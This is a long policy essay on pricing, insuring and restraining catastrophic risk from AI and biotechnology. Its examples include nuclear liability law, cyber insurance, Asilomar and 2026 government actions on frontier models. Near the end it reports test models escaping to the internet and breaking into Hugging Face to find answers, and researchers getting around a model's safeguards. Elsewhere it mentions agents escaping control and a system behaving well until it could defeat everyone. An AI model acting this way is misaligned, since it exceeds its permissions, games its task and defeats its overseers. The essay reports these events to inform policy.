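The economist Charles Jones uses this kind of valuation to ask how much a country should spend on reducing existential risk from AI. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American. Spread over ten years, that is $10,000 a year, or about 11% of output per person. Less spending is justified if it would remove only part of the risk. According to Andrew Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture, some versions of Jones's model justify spending 1% of GDP a year even if nobody cares about future generations. In Jones's baseline version with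 purely selfish people, the figure is above 8%. For comparison, Jones puts the cost of limiting deaths during COVID-19 at around 4% of GDP.

These figures are budgets for prevention, not estimates of what to charge a developer. If nobody knew how to reduce the risk, the right safety budget would be close to zero, but the right charge could still be enormous.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make a similar case for governments in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They consider precautions that would cost the United States $400 billion over a decade and cut the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. In a population of about 330 million, that would save up to 330,000 lives on average, at roughly $1.2 million each. American agencies routinely approve rules that cost several times as much per life saved, so the precautions pass an ordinary cost-benefit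 test even without counting foreigners or future people.

The weak point is the assumption that the precautions would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If they achieved a tenth of that, each life saved would cost $12 million and the case for them would be marginal. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2030 at 0.01%, so on their figures no programme could have cut it by 0.1 points. Shulman and Thornley's argument relies partly on disasters that kill most people but leave survivors, which both groups in the tournament considered more likely than extinction.

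### Weitzman's dismal theorem

An argument by the economist Martin Weitzman seems to make this arithmetic pointless. In a 2009 paper on climate change, he showed that under some conditions the expected loss from a catastrophe is infinite, so people should give up almost anything to reduce the risk.

Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that consumption falls to a tenth of its present level, a 1 in 100 chance that it falls to a hundredth, and so on. If $\gamma$ is 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to people in the first case and 10,000 times as much in the second. Multiplying each of these values by its probability gives 10, then 100, then 1,000. Each worse outcome is ten times less likely but adds ten times more to the total, so the total grows without limit. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed.

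William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result needs special assumptions about the probabilities and about how people value very low consumption. One is that a fall towards zero consumption is infinitely bad. People don't treat death as infinitely bad, since they risk it by crossing roads to save a minute. Robert Pindyck similarly argued that the total is finite once there is a limit to how much an extra dollar can be worth. The value of a statistical life provides such a limit, since it makes the loss of everyone alive huge but finite.

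The critics seem right that the theorem can't be used to price the risk. An infinite loss would justify unlimited spending against each of AI, engineered viruses and asteroids, with no way to choose between them. The theorem's more modest lesson, that unlikely outcomes can account for most of the expected loss, still holds. Leigh notes that Jones's results suggest the same without relying on the theorem.

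### Future people and the discount rate

None of the figures so far includes people who haven't been born. About 130 million babies are born each year. If births would otherwise continue at that rate indefinitely, and each life is valued at $1 million, extinction would cost $130 trillion a year in lost future lives. The present value of that loss would be $130 trillion divided by the discount rate.

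| Discount rate | Value of future people | Total with the 8 billion alive today |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2,600 trillion | $10,600 trillion |
| 3% | $4,300 trillion | $12,300 trillion |
| 1% | $13,000 trillion | $21,000 trillion |
| 0.1% | $130,000 trillion | $138,000 trillion |

At the discount rates of 3 to 5% that economists commonly use, counting future people increases the loss by between a third and a half. That matters much less than whether we use the superforecasters' or the experts' probabilities. At a rate of 0.1%, future people outweigh everything else, and at zero the total loss has no limit unless humanity would eventually die out anyway.

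Many philosophers think a life should not count for less because it comes later. Shulman and Thornley still advise against building policy on that view, because it would require people today to make extreme sacrifices that voters would reject. They think a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve almost as much.

Counting animals complicates the total further. Leigh cites estimates that there are between 1,000 and 100,000 sentient vertebrates for every human, and an argument that most wild animals may suffer more than they flourish. If so, human survival might matter to them mainly because people could one day reduce that suffering, a possibility that no proposed charge takes into account.

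### One charge, calculated twice

Another commenter on Soares's essay tried to work out what AI companies would owe. He took the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and valued the world at 20 years of its output, or about $2,000 trillion. Spread over the 77 years from 2023, the charge is

$$\frac{0.0038 \times \$2{,}000\ \text{trillion}}{77} \approx \$99\ \text{billion a year}.$$

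With the experts' 3%, the same calculation gives about $780 billion. Other values for the loss change both results:

| Value of what extinction would destroy | Yearly charge at 0.38% | Yearly charge at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years of output ($2,000 trillion) | $99 billion | $780 billion |
| $1 million per living person ($8,000 trillion) | $395 billion | $3.1 trillion |
| The same, plus future people at a 1% discount rate ($21,000 trillion) | $1 trillion | $8.2 trillion |
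| $10 million per living person ($80,000 trillion) | $3.9 trillion | $31 trillion |

The whole industry would share the bill, so fewer than 20 leading developers might be able to pay $99 billion between them. A bill of $780 billion a year would be more than twice the entire value of a $300 billion firm.

Equal instalments also hide disagreement about when extinction might happen. Of the superforecasters' 0.38% risk, only 0.03 percentage points fall before 2050, compared with 1.1 points of the experts' 3%. If companies paid only for the risk up to 2050, still valuing the world at $2,000 trillion, the yearly charge would be about $22 billion on the superforecasters' forecast and $815 billion on the experts'. The gap would grow from eightfold to 37-fold. With Hubinger's 10% within a decade, the charge would be $20 trillion a year, about a fifth of world output, and would stop the work altogether.

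For biology, the superforecasters' figures give a much smaller bill. In a survey after the tournament, they put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 0.01%. At that risk, the bill would be about $2.6 billion a year, or $2.6 million for each of 1,000 laboratories, which funders could add to the cost of a grant. Toby Ord's estimate is 3.3% over a century, though he also counts disasters that people survive but never recover from. On his figure, each laboratory would owe $660 million a year.

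## Does insurance make dangerous industries safer?

Charging companies for risk makes people safer only if the companies respond by taking more care. Insurers have long charged for risk, with mixed results. An insured company has less reason to be careful because the insurer will bear the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. But this gives the insurer a reason to inspect the company and insist on precautions. American nuclear power is probably the best example of insurers doing this well, while critics think cyber insurers have done it badly.

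### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

When the US government first offered licences for commercial nuclear power, most utilities refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, which nobody was selling. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which made insurance compulsory and capped what operators would owe the public after an accident. The cap helped encourage private investment, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fact sheet *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The Act now runs until the end of 2065 (Morgan Lewis, *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework*, 2024).

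After an accident, the money would come from these sources, in this order:

| Who pays | How much |
|---|---|
| Insurers | Up to $500 million per site |
| The owners of all 95 commercial reactors | Up to $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total, plus a surcharge of up to 5% |
| Taxpayers, if Congress agrees | No fixed amount |

The Congressional Research Service (2025) calls the owners' share a form of self-insurance by the industry. Owners pay it only after an accident. The government originally promised to cover losses above the private insurance, but it phased this out, partly because a government guarantee creates moral hazard too.

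According to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance*, the average annual premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, with a discount for further reactors at the same site. A single pool of companies, American Nuclear Insurers, sells all of this insurance. Its engineers inspect the plants, and the pool charges more for those they rate as riskier. Trout reports that these ratings tend to agree with the regulator's findings.

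The insurers also seem to have judged the overall danger better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 years of operation. An official report had put it at once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer. At their rate, one of today's 95 reactors would suffer such an accident about every four years. That hasn't happened, so the plants have presumably become much safer.

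### Whether the cap subsidised risk

Critics object that the Act protects negligent operators and provides too little money for victims, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. The size of any subsidy depends on how likely the worst accidents are. Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. Insurers and reactor owners would pay about $16 billion of that. The other $84 billion is an expected cost of $840,000 per reactor per year, not much less than the average premium. If the chance is 1 in a million, the expected cost falls to $84,000.

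Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, defends this kind of cap. Bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, so a law that sets the cap well above that limit and requires the company to insure up to it leaves more money for victims. Trout also doubts that raising the cap far above $200 billion would make an AI developer more careful, and thinks the developer would just do less. But if a technology might kill everyone, doing less could be a large part of the benefit.

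His defence fits the Price-Anderson Act only partly, because the operator at fault doesn't pay the full $16 billion. Insurers pay the first $500 million, and the operator then owes at most about $166 million per reactor, the same as every other owner. Without the Act, a company with one reactor and $5 billion in other assets could lose everything, whereas under the Act it would lose the reactor and about $166 million. The Act therefore gives each operator less reason to be careful, but also a financial interest in how careful the other operators are.

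Congress made nuclear plant owners responsible for one another's accidents in 1975, but they did little to police one another until the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The plant where it happened already had liability insurance. The public backlash made owners realise that one careless operator could ruin them all, so they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. They also set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which accepts only members of the institute and uses its inspections to set premiums. When one utility's chief executive and chief operating officer ignored the institute's warnings, it forced them out by sharing those warnings with the company's board and the federal regulator.

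Scholars who have studied the institute consider it unusually effective. But it works alongside a regulator that can close a plant, and its members had just seen what an accident could do to their industry. Nuclear power is therefore good evidence for insurance combined with both of these, but much weaker evidence that insurance would work without them.

### Why cyber insurance has done less

Cyber insurance pays for losses from hacking and similar attacks. Its best-known critics include the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff, whose work Trout discusses at length. They find that insurers struggle to tell how good a company's security is, so they set prices mainly by features that are easy to check, such as its size and industry. They also find that insurers hire lawyers who help hacked companies keep damaging information hidden. This secrecy reduces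 what a company owes without making it safer, and it stops others from learning from the attack.

Insurance has improved cybersecurity somewhat, because many insurers won't cover a company unless its staff log in with a second proof of identity as well as a password. But insurance can also attract criminals, who may expect a larger ransom from an insured victim.

Trout points out that cyber insurance has been profitable. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet American cyber insurers had losses of only 32 cents per dollar of premiums that year. He takes this as evidence that insurers can price a new and changing risk, at least in total. But an insurer can price a risk correctly without reducing it. If attacks became twice as common and premiums doubled, the insurer would earn at least as much as before. The profits also depend on policies that exclude or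 limit coverage of the worst disasters.

Differences between the two industries help explain their results. American Nuclear Insurers has a few dozen large sites to monitor, engineers on staff, and no competitors for this cover. A cyber insurer has many small customers, and rivals can copy any safety advice it pays to develop. Like nuclear power, AI has few leading developers, but it changes at least as fast as hacking. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, an industry report that Trout led, says that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete is doubling roughly every four months, so records of past losses soon stop being a good guide to future ones.

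### Trout's framework

Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million of damage, and a safety system costing $400,000 a year would halve that chance. The system prevents $500,000 of damage a year on average, so an uninsured company should buy it. A fully insured company with a fixed premium has no reason to, because the insurer gets the benefit. The insurer can restore the incentive by offering a $500,000 discount for installing the system, or by making the company pay the first $90 million of any loss. The discount works only if the insurer can check that the system has been installed.

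In this example, a perfect insurer only restores the decision the company would have made without insurance. Insurance can reduce harm overall only if something was already making the company careless. Trout calls these causes distortions. A company may be judgment-proof, its managers may care mainly about the next quarter's profits, its founders may be overconfident, or it may expect the government to rescue it after a disaster. Competition can also leave too little money for safety research. An insurer can correct some of these distortions by charging the company every year for the risk of a remote disaster.

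Trout expects insurance to improve safety most for rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because companies already lose sales when frequent accidents hurt their customers. The studies of pollution insurance he reviews fit this pattern. Insurance sometimes seems to have made companies less careful about frequent, minor pollution, but it seems to have made them more careful about rare, serious accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks. Trout relies mostly on theory, though, and doesn't try to estimate the size of the effects.

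He changed his mind when he applied the framework to AI. His 2024 paper had recommended compulsory insurance partly because developers could not pay the damages they might owe. He now thinks this matters less than the race for market share, the neglect of safety research, developers' shared reputation, and overconfidence. He judged ability to pay against a claim of $20 billion, roughly the limit of commercial cover. The largest single policies are in the low billions, and only a few companies hold several of them.

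His financial figures are out of date. They come from 2025, when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion and he thought a sudden $20 billion bill might bankrupt it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that business spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025 and looked likely to accelerate in 2026. If the leading start-ups' revenue has grown too, a $20 billion bill would threaten them less than it did, which would strengthen his conclusion. But a company can't compensate victims with revenue it has already spent on its next model.

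### One insurer for a few catastrophes

Trout proposes requiring only the few frontier developers to buy insurance, with coverage limits of perhaps $2 billion or more. The policies would cover only named catastrophes, and insurers could not exclude dangers such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Developers could not meet the requirement through a subsidiary that insured only its parent company, because such an insurer would have little reason to challenge its parent.

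Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover, for 6 to 10% of that amount a year. That is roughly 30 to 45 times what nuclear operators pay for each dollar of cover. He expects insurers to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year.

He would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, as nuclear operators did. If they failed to agree, the government would make insurance companies form a pool to cover them, probably at a higher price. Either way there would be one specialised insurer, which could pay for research that no developer would fund alone. Suppose a $50 million project would reduce the expected losses of each of five developers by $20 million. No developer would pay for it alone, but a mutual would, because its members would save $100 million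 in total.

The main weakness of a mutual is that the companies that need restraining would own the insurer. If they all underestimated the same danger, they could agree on low premiums and weak standards. Trout would require the insurer to have a high financial rating so that it could resist this pressure, but rating agencies know even less about AI than developers do. The mutual would also have so few members that each would have to watch the others closely. If five equal members shared a $2 billion loss, the one that caused it would pay only $400 million, and the other four would pay the rest.

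Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents and could gain from laws that increase demand for AI insurance. He says the company did not fund the research behind his framework. His conclusions don't especially favor the company, since he sees little reason to require insurance for the smaller accidents that such companies already cover.

### The AI insurance market in 2026

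Most insurance against AI accidents comes from ordinary policies that don't mention AI. A firm's professional liability policy, for example, might pay out if its AI agent gave a client bad advice. Insurers call this silent coverage, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that they have mostly failed to price it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risks adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

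A disaster can make insurance scarce and expensive, as happened with terrorism cover in the United States. Before September 2001, ordinary commercial policies usually covered terrorism at no extra cost. The September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then withdrew their cover or raised prices sharply. Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover as before. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that insurers could withdraw in a similar way after an AI disaster, and that this could turn $100 billion of direct damage into several trillion dollars of lost output.

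Some insurers are already withdrawing from AI coverage. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, has published exclusions for generative AI, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has filed its own.

Other companies have started to cover AI explicitly. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured against models losing accuracy over time. Armilla launched liability cover backed by Lloyd's in April 2025, and Trout's employer emerged publicly that July. Leung and colleagues relied largely on insurers' public statements, so a product that appears to cover a threat might not pay an actual claim.

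The hardest problem for insurers is that many customers use the same few models. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because of an AI failure. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $10 million in losses, and will hardly ever see more than 25 claims. If all 1,000 customers rely on one model that has a 1% chance per year of failing everywhere at once, the average annual loss is the same, but the insurer will owe nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. This is a realistic worry, because three providers account for more than 80% of business use.

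Catastrophe bonds are one way to find more money for such losses. Investors from outside the insurance industry might put up $500 million for three years and receive interest from the company that wants protection. If a specified disaster happens during those three years, the investors lose their money, which goes towards paying for the damage. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has used these bonds for earthquakes. An AI version would need a trigger as clear as an earthquake, which seismologists can measure within minutes. That could be difficult, because experts might argue for years about whether an AI system had caused a blackout.

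*Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests covering the worst AI disasters through catastrophe bonds, a mutual insurer and government support. It expects explicit AI cover worth billions of dollars to be possible by 2030 if insurers cooperate. Trout and Gabriel Weil have each proposed compulsory insurance for leading developers, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* does not include it in its main list of recommendations to governments.

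Government support would have its own problems. Tran (2026) notes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that states often back private insurance for nuclear accidents, but questions whether they should use public money to do the same for private AI companies whose work doesn't clearly produce a public good. Victims of an AI disaster may also live far from the government that promised to pay, in countries with weak courts and insurance markets.

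### Why extinction fails the tests of insurability

In 1982 Baruch Berliner set out criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. Leung and colleagues condense them into six tests, which a house fire passes easily:

| Test | House fire | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| The loss happens by chance | Usually | Only if nobody intends it |
| Insurers can estimate its probability and size | Yes, from long records | No, forecasts for AI alone range from about one in a million to 37% |
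| Losses are independent of one another | Mostly | No, one event kills everyone |
| The largest possible loss has a limit | Yes, the value of the house | About $8,000 trillion at $1 million per life |
| Both sides can accept the premium | Yes | A fair premium could exceed everything the company owns |
| Insurance doesn't make people much more careless | Yes, with inspections and shared costs | No, because the insurer gains nothing by checking |

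American property and liability insurers together have about $1.1 trillion to absorb unexpected losses, and extinction would cost more than 7,000 times that amount.

A risk can fail some of these tests and still be insurable. In 1957, insurers had no useful loss records for nuclear accidents and the possible cost was enormous, so Congress capped liability and spread it across the industry. Insurers can also cope with uncertainty if they know what to look for. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and managed fairly well during COVID-19, while business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Trout suggests requiring AI insurers to search systematically for unfamiliar dangers.

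Caps, pools, bonds and government guarantees do not work for extinction. They all move a loss from some people to others who can bear it better, and extinction would leave no one to take on the loss.

### Insuring smaller disasters to prevent the largest

Trout hopes that precautions against insurable disasters will also make extinction less likely, to the extent that the two risks are correlated. Suppose 60% of the risk of extinction from AI comes from failures that would also cause insurable disasters, such as agents escaping their developers' control. If insurers' demands halved those failures, the risk of extinction would fall by 30%.

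This seems plausible for some dangers. An insurer that might have to pay $2 billion after an escape would want developers to monitor their agents and test new models before using them. Those precautions could also stop a more dangerous escape. But they would do nothing about a system that behaved well until it could defeat everyone. Weil's punitive damages have the same weakness.

Even where the two risks have a common cause, an insurer may ask for the wrong precautions. Suppose one measure would cut the chance of a $2 billion accident by one percentage point, and another would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth of a point. The first would save the insurer $20 million on average and the second would save it nothing, although at $1 million per life the second would be worth $8 trillion to the world. If a developer's safety team had time for only one, the insurer would press for the first,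 so a regulator would have to insist on the second.

Insurers can do little about some dangers, and Trout himself writes that "Insurers will never replace the police." Companies can't buy insurance for harm they cause deliberately, and a government running a secret weapons project doesn't need a policy.

Insurance could also help a dangerous industry grow, which was one of the aims of the Price-Anderson Act. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* likewise presents insurance as a way to give businesses confidence to use AI agents more widely. If insurers' precautions halved the risk from each powerful model, but developers built three times as many, the total risk would rise by about half.

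Trout argues that even a crude premium, based on little more than the size of a developer's operations, would discourage developers from expanding too fast. Mandatory insurance with high premiums might therefore reduce the risk of extinction by slowing developers down, even if insurers were poor judges of safety. Cheap cover with a government guarantee could increase the risk, because developers could expand without paying for the danger they added.

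## How well have scientists, firms and governments held back?

Nobody yet has to pay a premium for putting all of humanity at risk. When people have held back from dangerous work, they have done so because of their own caution, a treaty, a condition on a grant or a government order. The record of such restraint is mixed. If institutions always failed as theories of free-riding suggest, restraint should be rare and short-lived.

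### Asilomar

In the early 1970s, Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford learned to join DNA from different organisms, and Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that bacteria could copy the combined DNA. Some biologists worried about what such bacteria might do if they escaped. In July 1974, Berg and his colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments until scientists could discuss them at a conference. The experiments had not yet harmed anyone, as Sundaram (2023) points out in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*. Berg later recalled that there was no evidence either way about whether they were dangerous.

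The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, in California. The participants agreed to use stricter containment for experiments with higher estimated risk and to keep postponing some experiments, including those that used DNA from dangerous pathogens. Their recommendations became the basis of American regulation and influenced rules in much of the world.

Nobody inspected laboratories during the moratorium, but as far as anyone can tell, researchers respected it. It delayed them by about seven months, and few laboratories were able to do the experiments anyway. Researchers did not always follow the rules that came after it. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing to clone the gene for insulin, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work.

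Critics suspected that the scientists at Asilomar wanted to prevent stricter regulation by outsiders. According to Sundaram, the participants included about 150 molecular biologists and only one bioethicist, and the agenda left out gene therapy and biological warfare. The feared accidents never happened, and within about five years NIH had relaxed many of the rules. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can agree to a short delay, but not that they would give up valuable research for decades.

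### The Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that prohibits countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, came into force a month after Asilomar. President Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same, a fairly small sacrifice for a country with thousands of nuclear weapons.

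The Soviet Union was one of the three official sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation founded around the time the treaty was signed and ratified. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

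The Biological Weapons Convention provided no inspectors. A country that suspected another could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. When anthrax leaked from a military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists found this plausible, and Russia did not admit the leak until 1992.

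The programme's secrecy is discouraging for plans that rely on whistleblowers. At the 1% reporting rate in the earlier bounty example, a workforce of 20,000 would have produced about 200 informants. But the first senior scientist to defect, Vladimir Pasechnik, did so in 1989, about 15 years after Biopreparat was founded. Many employees knew little beyond their own tasks, and Soviet citizens could not easily leave or talk to foreigners. A company in an open society would find it much harder to keep such a secret, but a closed state might manage it again.

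From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated over adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001 because it thought inspectors would expose commercial and military secrets without catching violators. The objection had some force, since the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. In September 2025, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to verify compliance with the treaty using AI.

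### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with a danger that was much easier to monitor. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Governments first agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs and later to phase them out. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and countries have eliminated about 99% of the controlled substances. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

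Self-interest explains much of this. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that cutting the country's own CFCs would cost about $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, even if no other country made cuts. By Barrett's account, the US therefore had enough reason to act alone. Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits as it developed substitutes it could sell.

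The treaty also gave countries a reason to join, because members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and a fund to help pay for the change. Many of the substitutes for CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those too.

Governments report their own production, but anyone with the right instruments can check the total by sampling the air. In 2018, American scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced around half of the increase to eastern China, where some factories were using the gas to make insulating foam. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. The ozone layer could withstand several years of cheating before anyone noticed, but a single violation involving a pathogen able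 to kill everyone might cause extinction.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

In biology, the closest repeat of Asilomar was a voluntary pause by influenza researchers after scientists made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The pause on such work lasted from January 2012 to February 2013 (Selgelid 2016, *Gain-of-Function Research*). Meanwhile, an American advisory board first recommended leaving the detailed methods out of the two papers on the ferret experiments, then approved publishing revised versions in full.

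A series of accidents with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in American government laboratories then led the Obama administration to pause funding in October 2014 for some research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause covered experiments that could be expected to make these viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. Officials could find the projects easily because the government was paying for them. Twenty-one projects stopped, but NIH later let about half of them continue, including work on MERS. The pause did not apply to privately funded laboratories or other governments.

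Within those limits, the pause held until December 2017, when the government replaced it with case-by-case review by a panel of officials. The panel could review only projects that funding agencies sent it, and they sent only a handful over the next several years.

One grant that never reached the panel went to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2023 the health department's inspector general criticised NIH for not referring the grant and for weak monitoring. NIH relied on the researchers it funded to tell it when something had gone wrong, and EcoHealth had been almost two years late with a progress report on experiments with altered bat viruses. NIH maintained that these viruses were too different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source, and that the experiments did not meet its definition of risky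 research.

The Biden administration wrote a broader policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, Trump signed an order to replace it within 120 days, stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China, and suspend other such work until new rules were ready. Officials missed the deadline. NIH suspended dozens of grants, including some for tuberculosis research that the recipients said was not dangerous.

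Scientists have never agreed on what such rules should cover. According to the science policy scholar Roger Pielke, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch distinguishes three categories: work on existing pandemic agents such as smallpox, attempts to turn other pathogens into pandemic agents, and research whose pandemic risk nobody knows in advance. Governments already regulate the first closely. A rule against the third would be very hard to write, because if researchers could predict their results, they wouldn't need to do the experiment. Pielke would permit dangerous work only if it had a clear path to benefits, there was no risk-free alternative, and the researchers had publicly registered its location.

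### Mirror life

The response to mirror life began much earlier in the technology's development. Since the scientists' warning in December 2024, nobody is known to have announced a project to make a mirror bacterium. Kate Adamala, a biologist who had been working towards a mirror cell, gave up that goal and helped write the warning. Scientists discussed the danger at conferences in several countries in 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium.

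So far this restraint has required scientists to give up very little, because chemists can make mirror-image molecules for use as drugs without making a living cell. Deciding where to stop is harder. Some scientists would also rule out making a mirror ribosome, the machinery cells use to make proteins, because it would be a large step towards a complete organism. Others think this would sacrifice useful research to avoid a distant danger.

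No treaty prohibits mirror life, and no inspectors look for it. Scientists and funders know most of the laboratories with the necessary skills, which may be enough for now. It may not be enough if making a mirror cell becomes cheap, or if a company finds a profitable use for one.

### Two AI models withdrawn in one evening

People have called for restraint on AI more publicly and with less success. In March 2023, an open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading laboratory did. In October 2025, another statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed the statement, but it was not binding on developers.

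The US government has far more power over these companies, and it used some of it on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed an order for a voluntary arrangement under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, the order expressly disclaims any authority to require a licence.

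Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order came at 5:21 p.m. and did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

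Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from performing certain cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed. The government lifted the order after 19 days. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious use and coordinate with officials on future models. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations.

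Enforcement was very effective. The models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled, so the company could withdraw them worldwide within hours. The government could not have achieved this with an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

The process was much less impressive. Officials had published no criteria for such an order, and De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, reports that the White House also intended to keep the pre-release arrangement secret. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also went only to a limited group for its first two weeks. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether officials are restraining the most dangerous models or the companies they like least. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two were still in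 court over the label.

Withholding a model from the public also cannot prevent harm it causes during testing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on hacking problems. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes how the models exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to look for the answers.

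### Company leaders who want to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask for a pause. They said every company and country faced intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories, who included chief scientists and founders, disagreed about how useful such controls would be. Danny Sawyer of Google, quoted in The Decoder, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction.

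Dario Amodei of Anthropic, one of the signatories, went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly building its own successors and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like that of employees, that companies in democratic countries then agree on limits, and that their governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to accepting such evaluators.

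Other leaders responded within hours. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the call but doubted that research would slow, and suggested that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. That would be a much weaker restraint, since the models that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal test.

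Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. But if the nearest Chinese company is only about six months behind, as Scher and colleagues estimated, American companies could not delay that long alone without losing their lead. Amodei wants to keep the lead and maintain export controls on China while seeking its cooperation. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes China Daily's complaint that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global", and Trump's description of the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX".

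### The lawsuit against slowing down

Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs hope to represent paying subscribers across the United States. Their lead lawyer says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

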